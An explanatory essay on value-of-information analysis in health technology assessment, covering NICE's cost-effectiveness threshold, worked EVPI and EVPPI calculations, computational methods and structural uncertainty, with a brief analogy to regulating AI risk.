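# Value-of-information analysis in health technology assessment and what it suggests for AI risk regulation

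## The two decisions a health system makes about a new treatment

Value-of-information analysis is a way of calculating how much it would be worth to know more before making a decision. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020), a guide for the health economics society ISPOR, traces it to Bayesian decision theory, a branch of statistics in which people express their beliefs as probabilities and use them to choose between actions. Health economists took it up in the late 1990s because health systems often have to decide about a new treatment while the evidence is still limited. A health system can pay for the treatment now, refuse, or ask for more research first.

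Health technology assessment (HTA) is the formal review that informs this choice, and it is separate from licensing. A medicines regulator asks whether a drug is safe and effective enough to sell, while an HTA body asks what the drug adds to existing treatment, what it costs, and whether the health system should pay for it. England's HTA body is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), sponsored by the Department of Health and Social Care. When NICE recommends a treatment, the NHS must normally fund it within three months, according to NICE's appraisal manual (NICE, 2022). By its own count, NICE recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates, around 70 a year.

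### Health gained and health given up

To compare a cancer drug with a hip replacement, an HTA body needs a common unit of health. NICE uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is one year of life in full health or the equivalent, such as two years at half of full health. The quality weights come from surveys, and changing them can help some drugs and hurt others. NICE (2025) described a new set of weights to replace data from the 1990s. Researchers produced it by asking 1,200 members of the public to judge different states of health. NICE had adopted the new weights by August 2026, when Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warned on behalf of the drug industry's trade body that they could restrict access to medicines that improve life without lengthening it.

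The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is a treatment's extra cost divided by the extra QALYs it brings, or the price of one more QALY. A hypothetical drug that costs £10,000 more per patient than the existing treatment and adds half a QALY on average has an ICER of £20,000 per QALY.

Whether that is a good price depends on what else the money could do. The NHS has a fixed budget, so spending £10,000 on the new drug takes £10,000 from some other service, whose patients lose health. Economists call this loss the opportunity cost. The cost-effectiveness threshold is the most a health system will normally pay for one extra QALY, and in principle it should match the opportunity cost. If the NHS can produce a QALY elsewhere for £25,000, paying £40,000 for one leaves the population less healthy overall.

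NICE accepts this reasoning but says it lacks the information on competing programmes to set a precise figure, so it uses a range, currently £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. Below the range, a committee normally bases its decision on the ICER and the soundness of the estimates. Within the range, it must also discuss how uncertain the ICER is, any benefits not captured in the QALY, and health inequalities. The further the ICER rises above £35,000, the stronger the case for the treatment has to be. Treatments for very rare diseases have a separate and much higher threshold.

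Ratios are awkward to average and to compare across several options, so analysts usually restate the result as net benefit, which is health gained, valued at the threshold, minus extra cost:

**net benefit = (threshold × QALYs gained) − extra cost**

At £25,000 per QALY, the invented drug has a net benefit of (£25,000 × 0.5) − £10,000, or £2,500 per patient. In units of health, the population gains 0.1 of a QALY for each patient treated, because the drug brings 0.5 and the £10,000 would have bought 0.4 elsewhere. A negative net benefit would mean that the rest of the NHS loses more health than the drug's patients gain.

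The answer depends on the threshold. The drug's net benefit per patient is zero at £20,000 per QALY and £7,500 at £35,000. Naci (2026), drawing on statistical studies of how NHS spending affects health, estimates that producing one more QALY in the English NHS actually costs about £15,000. At that threshold the drug's net benefit is −£2,500, and many medicines that NICE has approved would also have a negative net benefit.

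### How ministers came to set the threshold

NICE's standard threshold range was £20,000 to £30,000 for about two decades. In 2024 the University of York reported that an agreement between government and industry committed NICE to keeping its threshold until 2029. But on 1 December 2025 the government announced a pharmaceutical trade deal with the United States. The UK agreed to spend more on new medicines and raise the threshold, in return for at least three years without American tariffs on British drug exports. Ministers took a new legal power to direct NICE on the threshold, and the range rose to £25,000 to £35,000 in April 2026.

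During the transition, the higher threshold could change the decision on a drug even though the evidence stayed the same. If a drug failed under the old range but might pass under the new one, NICE planned to hold back the refusal, wait for the direction, and then add £5,000 to the threshold without further committee discussion.

Many respondents to the government's consultation disliked the idea of ministers holding this power. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports 203 responses. Among people who explained their answer to the first question, 40% raised concerns about political interference, and 76% of all respondents opposed dropping NICE's duty to consult when it changes its methods at a minister's direction. The government went ahead, arguing that the threshold is "a matter of public policy" because it settles how much of the health budget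 goes to new treatments, and that NICE would keep control of its other methods. NICE also said that the government is right to decide what a tax-funded service spends on medicines.

A House of Lords committee found that ministers had not adequately explained the objective of the regulations or how they would be implemented, and a joint committee of both Houses reported an "unusual or unexpected use" of the power under which ministers made them. Both findings are in the UK Parliament's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (Amendment) Regulations 2026 Work package* (2026), along with motions against the regulations that lapsed when the session ended in April. In *Drugs*, a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Zubir Ahmed (2026) refused to publish the impact assessment, saying it contained commercially sensitive information. Pye (2026) reports in *Campaigners threaten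 legal action over move that 'ends' NICE independence* that two campaign groups threatened to sue in May.

Economists disagree about who should choose the threshold. The Office of Health Economics, a research organisation, says in *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold* that elected ministers arguably should, because the threshold ought to reflect wider aims such as attracting innovation, though it also asks whether any evidence lay behind the new range. Francis Ruiz, a policy adviser at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, objected in LSHTM's *Should the NHS pay more for treatments* (2025) that using the threshold for economic policy "muddies NICE's role". The disagreement is partly over whether "threshold" means the most the NHS will pay for a QALY or what it would cost to produce a QALY elsewhere in the NHS. A minister can set the first, but cannot decide how much health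 £25,000 would have produced in a stroke unit. If the official threshold is higher than the real opportunity cost, every net benefit that analysts calculate with it is too high.

It is harder to say how much health will be lost because of the change. In an analysis summarised by BMJ Group (2026), Cross, Claxton and Hill estimated that the trade deal would divert about £45 billion from other NHS care by 2036 and lead to 229,000 excess deaths, unless the government finds extra money. That estimate covers the whole commitment to raise spending on new medicines from 0.3% to 0.6% of national income, not just the threshold change. A published reply, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths*, argues that the figure relies on a contested estimate of opportunity cost and leaves out the deal's benefits. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines or new uses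 a year, and Marshall (2026) reported an early industry estimate that 15,000 patients a year could benefit, but neither figure accounts for the patients whose care would be displaced.

### Adopting on the average

The invented drug has so far had a single known effect, but real appraisals rely on estimates from trials that may be small, short or unlike ordinary practice. Analysts account for this uncertainty through probabilistic analysis, as Fenwick and colleagues describe. They give every uncertain input, such as the drug's effect on survival or the cost of a hospital stay, a probability distribution instead of a single number. A computer draws one value from each distribution, runs the model and records the costs and QALYs, then repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. Each run represents one possible truth, and the average over all the runs is the expected result. Running the model once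 with every input at its average is quicker, but in many models it gives the wrong expected result because costs and health do not change linearly with the inputs.

Five runs are enough to show the idea. Suppose we know the extra cost of the hypothetical drug for certain, but its effect could be any of five equally likely sizes.

| QALYs gained per patient | Value at £25,000 per QALY | Extra cost | Net benefit |
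|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | £2,500 | £10,000 | −£7,500 |
| 0.3 | £7,500 | £10,000 | −£2,500 |
| 0.5 | £12,500 | £10,000 | £2,500 |
| 0.7 | £17,500 | £10,000 | £7,500 |
| 0.9 | £22,500 | £10,000 | £12,500 |
| **Average: 0.5** | **£12,500** | **£10,000** | **£2,500** |

The expected net benefit is still £2,500, but there is now a 40% chance that paying for the drug is a mistake.

Medical researchers' standard way of handling this kind of doubt is to test for statistical significance. They assume that the new treatment is no better than the old one, and reject that assumption only if results at least as striking as theirs would occur less than, by convention, one time in twenty if it were true. A drug with a 60% chance of being worth its price would fall far short of passing this test.

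Karl Claxton, a University of York economist who co-wrote the 2026 estimate of deaths, argued that the significance test has no place in this decision. *The irrelevance of inference* (Claxton, 1999) calls the rules of inference arbitrary and "entirely irrelevant" to the choices that economic evaluations exist to inform. In his view, a health system should adopt whichever treatment has the highest expected net benefit, whether or not the difference is significant. On this rule, the NHS should pay for the invented drug.

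The statistician agabrio argues in *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance* that a health system cannot put off choosing between treatments, because patients who do not get the new drug get the old one. Waiting for significance is therefore a decision in favour of the old treatment. It does not matter which treatment is current practice, because a QALY lost by wrongly keeping the old drug is worth as much as a QALY lost by wrongly adopting the new one. Yet the significance test protects much more against wrongly adopting the new drug than against wrongly keeping the old one. If the NHS turned down the invented drug because its benefit was not statistically significant, it would lose an expected 100 QALYs for every 1,000 patients.

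The rule assumes that the decision-maker is neutral about risk, and so places zero value on an even chance of gaining or losing ten QALYs. A single patient might well feel otherwise, but the assumption is easier to accept for a body that judges some 70 treatments a year, because bad luck with one drug tends to offset good luck with another.

### Paying for more evidence

The uncertainty still matters. In two of the five rows above, the NHS would do better to refuse the drug, and finding out in time that one of those rows was true would save it £2,500 or £7,500 per patient. Claxton's second point was that the spread of possible results matters for a different decision, whether to get more information. The health system should use present evidence to choose a treatment, and ask separately whether a further study would be worth its cost.

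Two treatments can both be worth adopting now yet need different amounts of further research, as Claxton showed in a companion article on drug regulation, *Bayesian Approaches to the Value of Information* (1999). He compared four imaginary treatments, each with the same expected extra cost of $5,000 and the same expected gain in health. At a threshold of $50,000 per unit of health, a health system should adopt all four immediately. But the best size of further trial ranged from no trial at all to one with 2,129 patients, depending on how much evidence already existed, what it cost to study each patient, and how many people could benefit from the results. A regulator that requires two trials at the same level of significance from every manufacturer will therefore demand too much evidence for some drugs and too little for others. Claxton concluded that regulators should ask for more evidence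 only where its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost.

Uncertain results do not always justify more research, either. Fenwick and colleagues point out that a treatment's costs and effects may both be highly uncertain while every run of the model falls on the same side of the threshold. More evidence would then not change the decision, so in this framework it would have no value.

NICE does not fully separate the two decisions. Its committees weigh the uncertainty around an ICER when they decide whether to recommend a drug whose ICER is over £25,000, so they may reject one of two drugs with the same expected net benefit because its evidence is weaker. One defence of this practice, and the most serious objection to Claxton's rule, is that a health system that adopts a treatment on weak evidence may be unable to go back. Fenwick and colleagues note that practices are difficult to eliminate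 once clinicians have adopted them, and that early approval weakens the incentive to do the research that might have exposed a mistake. Claxton's original rule assumes that the health system can revise its choice at no cost when better evidence arrives. Later work, some of it by Claxton, added irrecoverable costs to the calculation. Including these costs can justify holding a promising drug back for a time, but it does not justify returning to the significance test, because the right amount of caution then depends on what a reversal would cost in the particular case.

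A regulator faces the same kind of decision when it judges whether the evidence of danger from an AI system is strong enough to restrict it. It can act on what it knows or wait for better evidence, but while it waits, people remain exposed to any risks and continue to receive any benefits of the system. Whether to pay for more testing is again a separate decision, with its own costs and expected return.

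## Calculating what perfect information is worth per patient

Analysts judge whether more evidence is worth paying for by first valuing an imaginary study that would remove all the uncertainty. This value, the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), is easy to calculate, and no real study of the same decision can be worth more. It equals the expected value of the best choice made after learning the truth, minus the expected value of the best choice made now.

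A hypothetical new drug costs £9,000 more per patient than the existing treatment. There is a 60% chance that it adds 0.5 QALYs per patient and a 40% chance that it adds only 0.1. At £30,000 per QALY, the middle of NICE's range, the larger effect is worth £15,000, for a net benefit of £6,000, and the smaller effect is worth £3,000, for a net benefit of −£6,000. The expected net benefit is (0.6 × £6,000) − (0.4 × £6,000), or £1,200, so under Claxton's rule the NHS should adopt the drug.

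Suppose the NHS could learn the true effect before choosing. If the effect were large, it would adopt the drug, as it would have done anyway, and gain £6,000 per patient. If the effect were small, it would keep the existing treatment and gain nothing instead of losing £6,000. Nobody knows beforehand whether the effect is large or small, so the expected value of choosing with perfect information is the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes, (0.6 × £6,000) + (0.4 × £0) = £3,600. The NHS can expect £1,200 without the information, so the EVPI is £2,400 per patient.

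A quicker calculation gives the same figure. Information has value only when it changes the choice, and here it would do so only if the drug's effect were small. Adopting the drug has a 40% chance of being a £6,000 mistake, so the expected cost is 0.4 × £6,000, or £2,400. This is why Fenwick and colleagues equate EVPI with the expected cost of uncertainty. At £30,000 per QALY, £2,400 is worth 0.08 QALYs, or about a month of full health per patient.

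### From simulation output to EVPI

Real models have dozens of uncertain inputs and sometimes more than two options. Rothery, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analytical Methods*, the technical companion to the ISPOR guide, give a general formula, which in terms of net benefit (NB) is:

**EVPI = E[max NB(d, θ)] − max E[NB(d, θ)]**

Here d is the option chosen, θ is the set of uncertain inputs, E is the average over the possible values of θ, and max means taking the best option. The first term takes the best option for each possible value of θ and then averages, because the decision-maker learns the true inputs before choosing. The second term averages first and then takes the best option, because the decision-maker knows only the averages and must pick one option for all cases.

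Analysts can calculate EVPI from the runs of the probabilistic analysis, once they have each option's net benefit in every run:

1. Average each option's net benefit over all the runs and keep the highest average, which is the value of choosing now.
2. In each run, take the net benefit of whichever option did best in that run. The average of these figures is the value of choosing with perfect information.
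3. Subtract the result of step 1 from the result of step 2.

Analysts can therefore calculate EVPI without running the model again, using runs like the five shown earlier for the £10,000 drug. The drug's average net benefit across those runs was £2,500. The old treatment was better in two runs, so the best available result in each was zero. The drug was better in the other three, where the best results were £2,500, £7,500 and £12,500. The average of the five best results is £4,500, so the EVPI is £4,500 minus £2,500, or £2,000 per patient.

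*An Early Trial‐Based Cost‐Effectiveness Analysis of Extracorporeal Shockwave Therapy*, a study of a treatment for diabetic foot ulcers, uses a quicker method. It records the loss in each run from not having picked the best option, then averages the losses. For the five runs, the losses are £7,500, £2,500 and three zeros, which again average £2,000.

When there are only two options, analysts can sometimes calculate EVPI without simulation. If the difference in net benefit between the options is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then EVPI = σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. Rothery and colleagues note that most real problems do not allow an exact formula.

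### How the threshold changes the answer

A different threshold changes the net benefit of each outcome, and it may also change which option is best on current evidence. For the invented drug:

| Threshold per QALY | Net benefit if effect is 0.5 | Net benefit if effect is 0.1 | Expected net benefit | Choice now | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £15,000 | −£1,500 | −£7,500 | −£3,900 | Reject | £0 |
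| £25,000 | £3,500 | −£6,500 | −£500 | Reject | £2,100 |
| £30,000 | £6,000 | −£6,000 | £1,200 | Adopt | £2,400 |
| £35,000 | £8,500 | −£5,500 | £2,900 | Adopt | £2,200 |

At a threshold of £25,000 per QALY, the NHS should reject the drug but risks missing a good treatment, so perfect information is worth 0.6 × £3,500 = £2,100 per patient. At £35,000, it should adopt the drug but risks paying for a poor one, so perfect information is worth 0.4 × £5,500 = £2,200. At £15,000, roughly Naci's estimate of what it costs the NHS to produce a QALY, the drug is poor value even if the larger effect is real. Learning the true effect could not change the decision, so perfect information is worth nothing.

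The drug's EVPI rises from zero at a threshold of £18,000 to a peak of about £2,540 at £26,500, then falls slowly and reaches zero again at £90,000. The peak comes at the drug's ICER because the two options are exactly tied at that threshold. Rothery and colleagues advise analysts to state the threshold with every result or to draw the whole curve. In their illustration, perfect information is worth more than the research would cost only at thresholds between $19,000 and $38,000 per QALY. In the Netherlands, the curve is a standard part of any model-based evaluation. The national guidance by Knies, Feenstra and colleagues (2024), *Onzekerheid en Value of Information analyses* ("Uncertainty and value of information analyses"), says the curve should extend at least as far as the ICER.

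The same guidance calls for a second graph, the cost-effectiveness acceptability curve, which plots the share of simulation runs in which a treatment is worth its price at each threshold. People can easily mistake this share for a measure of the need for more research. The invented drug has a 60% chance of being worth its price at both £25,000 and £30,000. Rejecting it at the lower threshold is therefore wrong 60% of the time, and adopting it at the higher one is wrong 40% of the time. Yet EVPI is lower at £25,000, because each error there costs £3,500 instead of £6,000.

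The gap can be much wider than that. When two treatments are tied on average and the difference between them is normally distributed, either choice has a 50% chance of being wrong, and the formula above reduces to about 0.4σ. Perfect information is then worth about £40 per patient if the standard deviation is £100, and about £4,000 if it is £10,000. It can also be worth a lot when the chance of error is small. A drug that is worth adopting on average but has a 2% chance of losing £150,000 per patient has an EVPI of £3,000, more than in the running example. Knies and colleagues make a similar point, that a decision can still carry risk when it is the best choice in nearly all the simulation runs.

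### Which inputs are worth learning about

EVPI covers every input at once, which is little help to someone deciding whether to fund a trial, a cost survey or a longer follow-up. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the expected gain from learning some inputs exactly while the others remain uncertain. If φ now stands for the inputs to be learned:

**EVPPI(φ) = E[max E(NB | φ)] − max E[NB]**

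The inner average, E(NB | φ), is an option's expected net benefit once φ is known.

Suppose the invented drug's extra cost is also uncertain, and equally likely to be £8,000 or £10,000 whatever the effect turns out to be. The average cost is still £9,000, so the expected net benefit at £30,000 per QALY is still £1,200. EVPI also stays at £2,400, because at either cost the drug is worth having if the effect is large and not worth having if it is small.

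The drug's expected gain is 0.34 QALYs, worth £10,200. If the NHS learned only the cost, the drug's expected net benefit would be £2,200 at the lower cost and £200 at the higher one. The NHS would adopt it either way, so the EVPPI of the cost is zero. If the NHS learned only the effect, it would adopt the drug at 0.5 QALYs and reject it at 0.1, as it would with perfect information about everything. The EVPPI of the effect is therefore the full £2,400.

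According to *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating*, an input is more likely to have a large EVPPI if its true value is very uncertain and it strongly influences net benefit, but how uncertain the decision is also matters. The drug's cost is uncertain and moves net benefit by £2,000, but it cannot change the choice at this threshold.

At £25,000, learning the cost can change the decision. The expected health gain is worth £8,500, so the NHS would adopt the drug at the lower cost, for an expected net benefit of £500, and reject it at the higher cost. The EVPPI of the cost is half of £500, or £250. The EVPPI of the effect is £2,100, which is also the total EVPI. The two EVPPIs add up to £2,350, more than the total, because learning the cost adds no value once the effect is known.

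The EVPPIs of individual inputs can also add up to less than the value of learning all the inputs together. Take a drug with an expected net benefit of £3,000 and two independent inputs, each equally likely to raise or lower it by £2,000. One bad result alone would still leave an expected net benefit of £1,000, so the drug would still be worth using and each input has an EVPPI of zero. If both results are bad, which happens one time in four, net benefit falls to −£1,000, so learning both inputs is worth £250.

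For this reason, analysts usually calculate EVPPI for a group of inputs that one study could measure together. *Estimating Multiparameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information* (Strong, Oakley and Brennan, 2013) does this for a hypothetical choice between two drugs, with 19 uncertain inputs and an EVPI of £1,047 per patient. Learning how many patients respond to each drug was worth £248. Also learning how much a response improves quality of life raised this to £841, while learning only how long the response lasts was worth £536. A trial that measured only response rates would therefore have less than a third of the potential value of one that also included a quality-of-life questionnaire.

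### Why EVPPI is slow to compute

EVPPI is much harder to compute than EVPI because it requires calculating an average inside another average. The traditional method is nested simulation. A computer draws one value of the input of interest, holds it fixed, and runs the model many times with new draws of all the other inputs. It averages each option's net benefit across these runs and records the highest average. It then draws another value of the input and repeats the process. EVPPI is the average of the recorded values minus the expected net benefit of choosing now.

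Strong and colleagues describe a typical case in which the model simulates patients one at a time and needs 10,000 of them for a stable result. With 1,000 draws in the outer loop and 1,000 in the inner loop, the computer has to simulate 10 billion patient histories. Correlated inputs make the calculation harder, because the analyst must then work out how the remaining inputs would be distributed given each value of the one held fixed.

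Using too few inner runs makes the estimate too high. The average of a few runs is noisy, and picking the highest average tends to pick one that is too high by chance. Strong and colleagues tested this on the 19-input model with a total of 10,000 runs. With 1,000 outer draws of 10 inner runs each, they estimated the EVPPI of the response inputs at £352, when the true value is £248. Using 10 outer draws of 1,000 inner runs each almost removed the bias, but left a standard error of £140.

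In some models, the analyst can replace the remaining inputs with their averages and drop the inner loop. This works if those inputs are independent of the input of interest and enter the formula only through sums, or through products of independent inputs. The invented drug's cost is simply subtracted, so using its average of £9,000 throughout gives the right EVPPI for the effect. Madan, Ades and colleagues (2014), in *Strategies for Efficient Computation of the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information*, worked out which other kinds of model permit similar shortcuts.

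### The regression method

Strong, Oakley and Brennan showed how to estimate EVPPI for models of any form from the simulation runs that analysts already have. In each run, the net benefit equals the average net benefit for that value of the input of interest, plus noise from the other inputs that averages out to zero. Estimating the inner average is therefore a regression problem, like drawing a line through a cloud of points.

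The analyst plots the drug's net benefit in each run against the input of interest and fits a curve. The height of the curve at any value of the input estimates the expected net benefit if the input were known to have that value. The analyst then replaces each run's net benefit with the height of the curve at that run's input value, and follows the three steps of the EVPI calculation.

In the running example, regression amounts to sorting the runs into two piles and averaging the net benefit in each. Sorting by cost gives averages of £2,200 and £200, so the drug is the better choice in both piles. Sorting by effect gives £6,000 and −£6,000, so the drug is the better choice in only one. Real inputs take a continuous range of values, and their relationship with net benefit may not be a straight line, so Strong and colleagues used flexible curves. They used either a generalised additive model,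 which adds together a smooth curve for each input, or a Gaussian process, which assumes only that similar inputs give similar results and works better when several inputs interact.

Both versions estimated the value of the response inputs at about £235 from 10,000 runs of the 19-input model, with a standard error of £16 or £17. Nested simulation needed around ten million runs for similar accuracy. In a second model, which followed patients through 20 time periods, nested simulation took 1.8 hours and the additive model took less than a second. Both models were simple illustrations. The advantage would be greater with a slower model, because the regression takes the same time however long the model takes to run. Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2015), in *A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value of Information*, compared the newer methods on their own case study and also concluded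 that nonparametric regression was the best way to calculate EVPPI efficiently.

Strong and colleagues warn that the additive model is likely to fail with more than about six interacting inputs. The Gaussian process took around three minutes in their tests and slows down sharply as the number of runs grows. *Estimating the expected value of partial perfect information in health economic evaluations* (2016), by the same three researchers as the review, speeds up the Gaussian process with a technique from spatial statistics. In *Multilevel and Quasi Monte Carlo Methods*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2021) judge that regression is still not practicable when there are many inputs of interest and their estimates are highly correlated. They return to nested simulation, in a form that needs less computation.

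### Software and newer methods

Analysts no longer need to program this themselves, because the Sheffield Accelerated Value of Information (SAVI) website applies the regression method to simulation results they upload. Knies and colleagues tell Dutch analysts to use SAVI first and to follow up with full simulation if the EVPPI is large. They also recommend repeating the calculation with several sets of simulation runs, since SAVI does not report a standard error.

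People who write code can use Jackson and Heath's *voi*, a free package for the statistical language R that calculates EVPI, EVPPI and the value of particular studies. The ConVOI Group, the research network behind the project, says the package includes all of SAVI's EVPPI methods and others designed for large numbers of inputs. According to *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, a tutorial based on a cancer trial, the package uses an additive model for up to four inputs and a Gaussian process for five or more, and it does report standard errors.

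Mathematicians are still looking for faster methods, and often use EVPPI as one of several test problems. *Nested Expectations with Kernel Quadrature* (2025) replaces the simple averages in nested simulation with weighted ones, and tests this on a health model with 17 inputs in the inner loop. *Quantum speedup of non-linear Monte Carlo problems* (2025) gives an algorithm for quantum computers. Halving the error takes about four times as many runs in an ordinary simulation, but would take only about twice the work with the quantum algorithm. Neither new method is likely to change a funding decision soon, because the regression method is already fast enough for most health models.

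### An upper limit on the value of research

The shockwave study notes that people often interpret EVPI as "the maximum cost that should be spent on further research". This is correct as an upper limit, once analysts have multiplied the figure by the number of patients whose treatment depends on the answer. Rothery and colleagues explain that a study that costs more than the population's EVPI cannot be worthwhile, while one that costs less may or may not be. Real trials are finite and leave some uncertainty, and some patients receive the worse treatment while a trial runs. Whether a trial is worth its cost depends on its expected value of sample information (EVSI), which never exceeds the EVPPI of the inputs it measures.

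A low EVPI also does not mean that a treatment is good, or that paying for it is safe. In the first row of the table, EVPI is zero because the drug is certain to be poor value. Knies and colleagues add that when research would cost more than it could be worth, a payer can still reduce its risk in other ways, such as negotiating a discount. If the invented drug's manufacturer cut the extra cost from £9,000 to £3,000, the NHS would break even in the worst case at £30,000 per QALY, and EVPI would fall from £2,400 to zero without any research.

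The limit is also only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it. If the chance of the larger effect were 50% instead of 60%, EVPI at £30,000 would be £3,000, and if it were 70%, £1,800. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) proposes repeating the standard calculation for every set of probabilities that analysts consider admissible, which here would give a range instead of a single figure. But that range would still cover only the uncertainties in the model. If the model assumes that the drug's benefit lasts for life, the £2,400 leaves out the possibility that the benefit wears off after two years.

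## Uncertainty the model leaves out and the use of expert judgement

If analysts make a model's distributions too narrow, or treat something unknown as fixed, the same option comes out best in nearly every run and research appears to be worth little. An EVPI close to zero can therefore mean that the evidence is good or that the analysts were overconfident.

The invented drug shows how large the difference can be. At £30,000 per QALY, its net benefit is either £6,000 or −£6,000 per patient, so the EVPI depends entirely on the probability of the larger effect:

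| Chance of the larger effect | Expected net benefit | Choice now | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | £0 | Tied | £3,000 |
| 60% | £1,200 | Adopt | £2,400 |
| 80% | £3,600 | Adopt | £1,200 |
| 95% | £5,400 | Adopt | £300 |

An analyst who is 60% sure of the larger effect and one who is 95% sure would both adopt the drug, but the first would value perfect information eight times as highly as the second would. Statisticians call a probability held before seeing new data a prior. When there is little evidence, as with many new drugs and most dangers from AI, the prior rests largely on judgement.

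### Four credible answers for one cancer drug

Analysts can also choose the wrong kind of model. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about the form of the model rather than the values of its inputs. In cancer appraisals, it often comes from predicting how long patients will live after a trial ends. A drug's QALYs depend on average survival over a lifetime, but most trials stop while many patients are still alive.

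Analysts estimate survival beyond the end of a trial by fitting a curve to the trial data and extending it. Each type of curve makes a different assumption about the hazard, which here means the risk of dying at a given moment for patients who are still alive. For example, an exponential curve keeps the hazard constant, while a log-logistic curve allows it to rise and then fall. Latimer and Adler (2022) explain in *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival* that several curves can fit the same trial data well and still predict very different lifetimes.

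Their example is pembrolizumab, which NICE appraised for advanced cancer of the oesophagus and its junction with the stomach. The committee judged four survival models credible. One used a single log-logistic curve. Two others split the trial into periods and extended a log-logistic curve from the last period, and one of these also assumed that the drug's effect would wane. The fourth also split the trial but used a generalised gamma curve, which is more flexible. Depending on the model, pembrolizumab added between 0.50 and 1.07 QALYs per patient, and the cost per QALY in the least favourable analysis was double that in the most favourable.

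At £30,000 per QALY, the gap of 0.57 QALYs is worth £17,100 per patient. A probabilistic analysis of any one of the four models would vary the parameters of its curve but not its type. The resulting EVPI would leave out the disagreement between the models, however many runs the analyst made.

Longer follow-up could show which curve was right. Latimer and Adler report that NICE rigorously reappraises medicines in the Cancer Drugs Fund, but that other reviews are rarely comprehensive, so many extrapolations go unchecked. Newer methods for valuing research do not necessarily account for structural uncertainty either. *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research* (2026) lists it among the factors that affect health decisions, but puts a value only on resolving uncertainty about inputs and unexplained differences between patients.

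### Scenarios, averages and extra inputs

Suppose the invented drug's benefit might wear off after two years instead of lasting for life. If it did, the larger effect would be 0.2 QALYs instead of 0.5, for a net benefit of −£3,000, while the smaller effect would still be 0.1 QALYs.

The usual approach is to run the model under each assumption and present the results as separate scenarios. If the benefit lasts, the expected net benefit is still £1,200 and EVPI is still £2,400. If the benefit wears off, the expected net benefit is −£4,200 and EVPI is zero, because the drug is poor value whichever effect is real. The choice therefore depends on how long the benefit lasts, but the scenarios don't show which assumption is more likely. Bojke, Claxton and colleagues point out in *Defining and characterising structural uncertainty in decision analytic models* (2006) that this leaves the decision-maker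 to judge how credible each assumption is.

Model averaging gives each model a weight. If analysts think there is an 80% chance that the benefit lasts, the drug's expected net benefit is (0.8 × £1,200) − (0.2 × £4,200), or £120. The NHS should still adopt it, but by a narrow margin, and EVPI rises to £2,760, more than in either scenario. Bojke and Claxton (2005) found a similar pattern in *Characterising Structural Uncertainty in Decision Analytic Models*, when they tried several remedies on four real models. The alternative structures made little difference to cost-effectiveness in some cases and changed the best option in others. EVPI was particularly sensitive, and rose substantially once they included structural uncertainty.

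The weights are hard to set. Analysts can base them on how well each model fits or predicts data, but Strong, Oakley and Chilcott (2012), in *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models*, note that researchers almost never observe the lifetime costs and health that these models are meant to predict for each option. Two years of results may help analysts choose between curves for those years, but they don't test what the curves predict for the next ten. Averaging also covers only the models that someone has built. If all of them are wrong, collecting more data will not make the weights settle on a correct one.

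A third approach turns the structural choice into an uncertain input. The analyst would add an input for how long the benefit lasts, give it a probability distribution and calculate its EVPPI. If the NHS learned that the benefit wears off, it would reject the drug and avoid an expected loss of £4,200. There is a 20% chance that the benefit wears off, so learning how long it lasts is worth £840 per patient. Bojke and Claxton found that this method could show whether evidence on a structural question was worth collecting, while scenarios and averaging could not. But they could apply it to only two of their four models, and it does not work for more complex problems, such as a rival treatment that the model omits. It also needs a probability distribution for an input that may have hardly any data behind it.

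### Estimating the model's own error

All three approaches require analysts to name the alternatives. Strong, Oakley and Chilcott proposed keeping a single model and estimating how wrong it might be. They write the true result as the model's result plus an error term, called the discrepancy:

**Z = f(X) + δ**

Here Z is the true net benefit, f(X) is the model's result when all its inputs are correct, and δ is the error that remains because the model simplifies reality. Few people could say how large δ is for a whole model, so the method breaks the model into small steps. At each step, the analyst asks whether the formula would give the right answer if its inputs were right. If not, the analyst adds an error term with its own probability distribution and reruns the whole model.

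They tested this on a simplified version of a model that NICE had used to assess exercise on prescription, which aims to prevent heart disease, stroke and diabetes. One formula assumed that a patient with two diseases costs as much as two patients with one disease each. They added 48 error terms, usually with a standard deviation of 5% of the quantity concerned.

| Version of the model | Mean net benefit per person | 95% interval | Chance of being worth its price at £20,000 per QALY |
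|---|---|---|---|
| Original | £247 | −£315 to £1,002 | 77% |
| With error terms | £247 | −£886 to £1,444 | 66% |
| Rebuilt | £71 | −£273 to £572 | 59% |

They did not report an EVPI, but the formula for two options and a normal distribution gives roughly £45 per person in the original model and £130 with the error terms. By this estimate, ignoring the model's flaws would have understated the value of perfect information by about two-thirds.

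The method also showed which flaws mattered. Most of the added uncertainty came from the formula for how many people would develop each disease, which assumed that the share of people who keep exercising never changes. Strong and colleagues rebuilt that part so that the share falls every year, and the average net benefit dropped by more than two-thirds. The error terms alone could not have revealed this drop because their average was zero, so they widened the range of results without moving its centre.

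The 5% figure was the researchers' informal judgement. They halved or doubled it for different groups of terms, in 81 combinations, and found the same weak formula each time. But a full estimate of uncertainty would need more defensible numbers, which they accept are difficult to produce.

### Asking experts for probabilities

All of these remedies except plain scenarios need probabilities that data may not supply, so analysts often turn to experts. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) cites a review that found expert judgement in 23 of 25 company submissions to NICE. Using expert judgement often means asking a few clinicians which survival curve looks most plausible. In structured expert elicitation, which is more formal, experts express their beliefs, and how unsure they are, as probability distributions.

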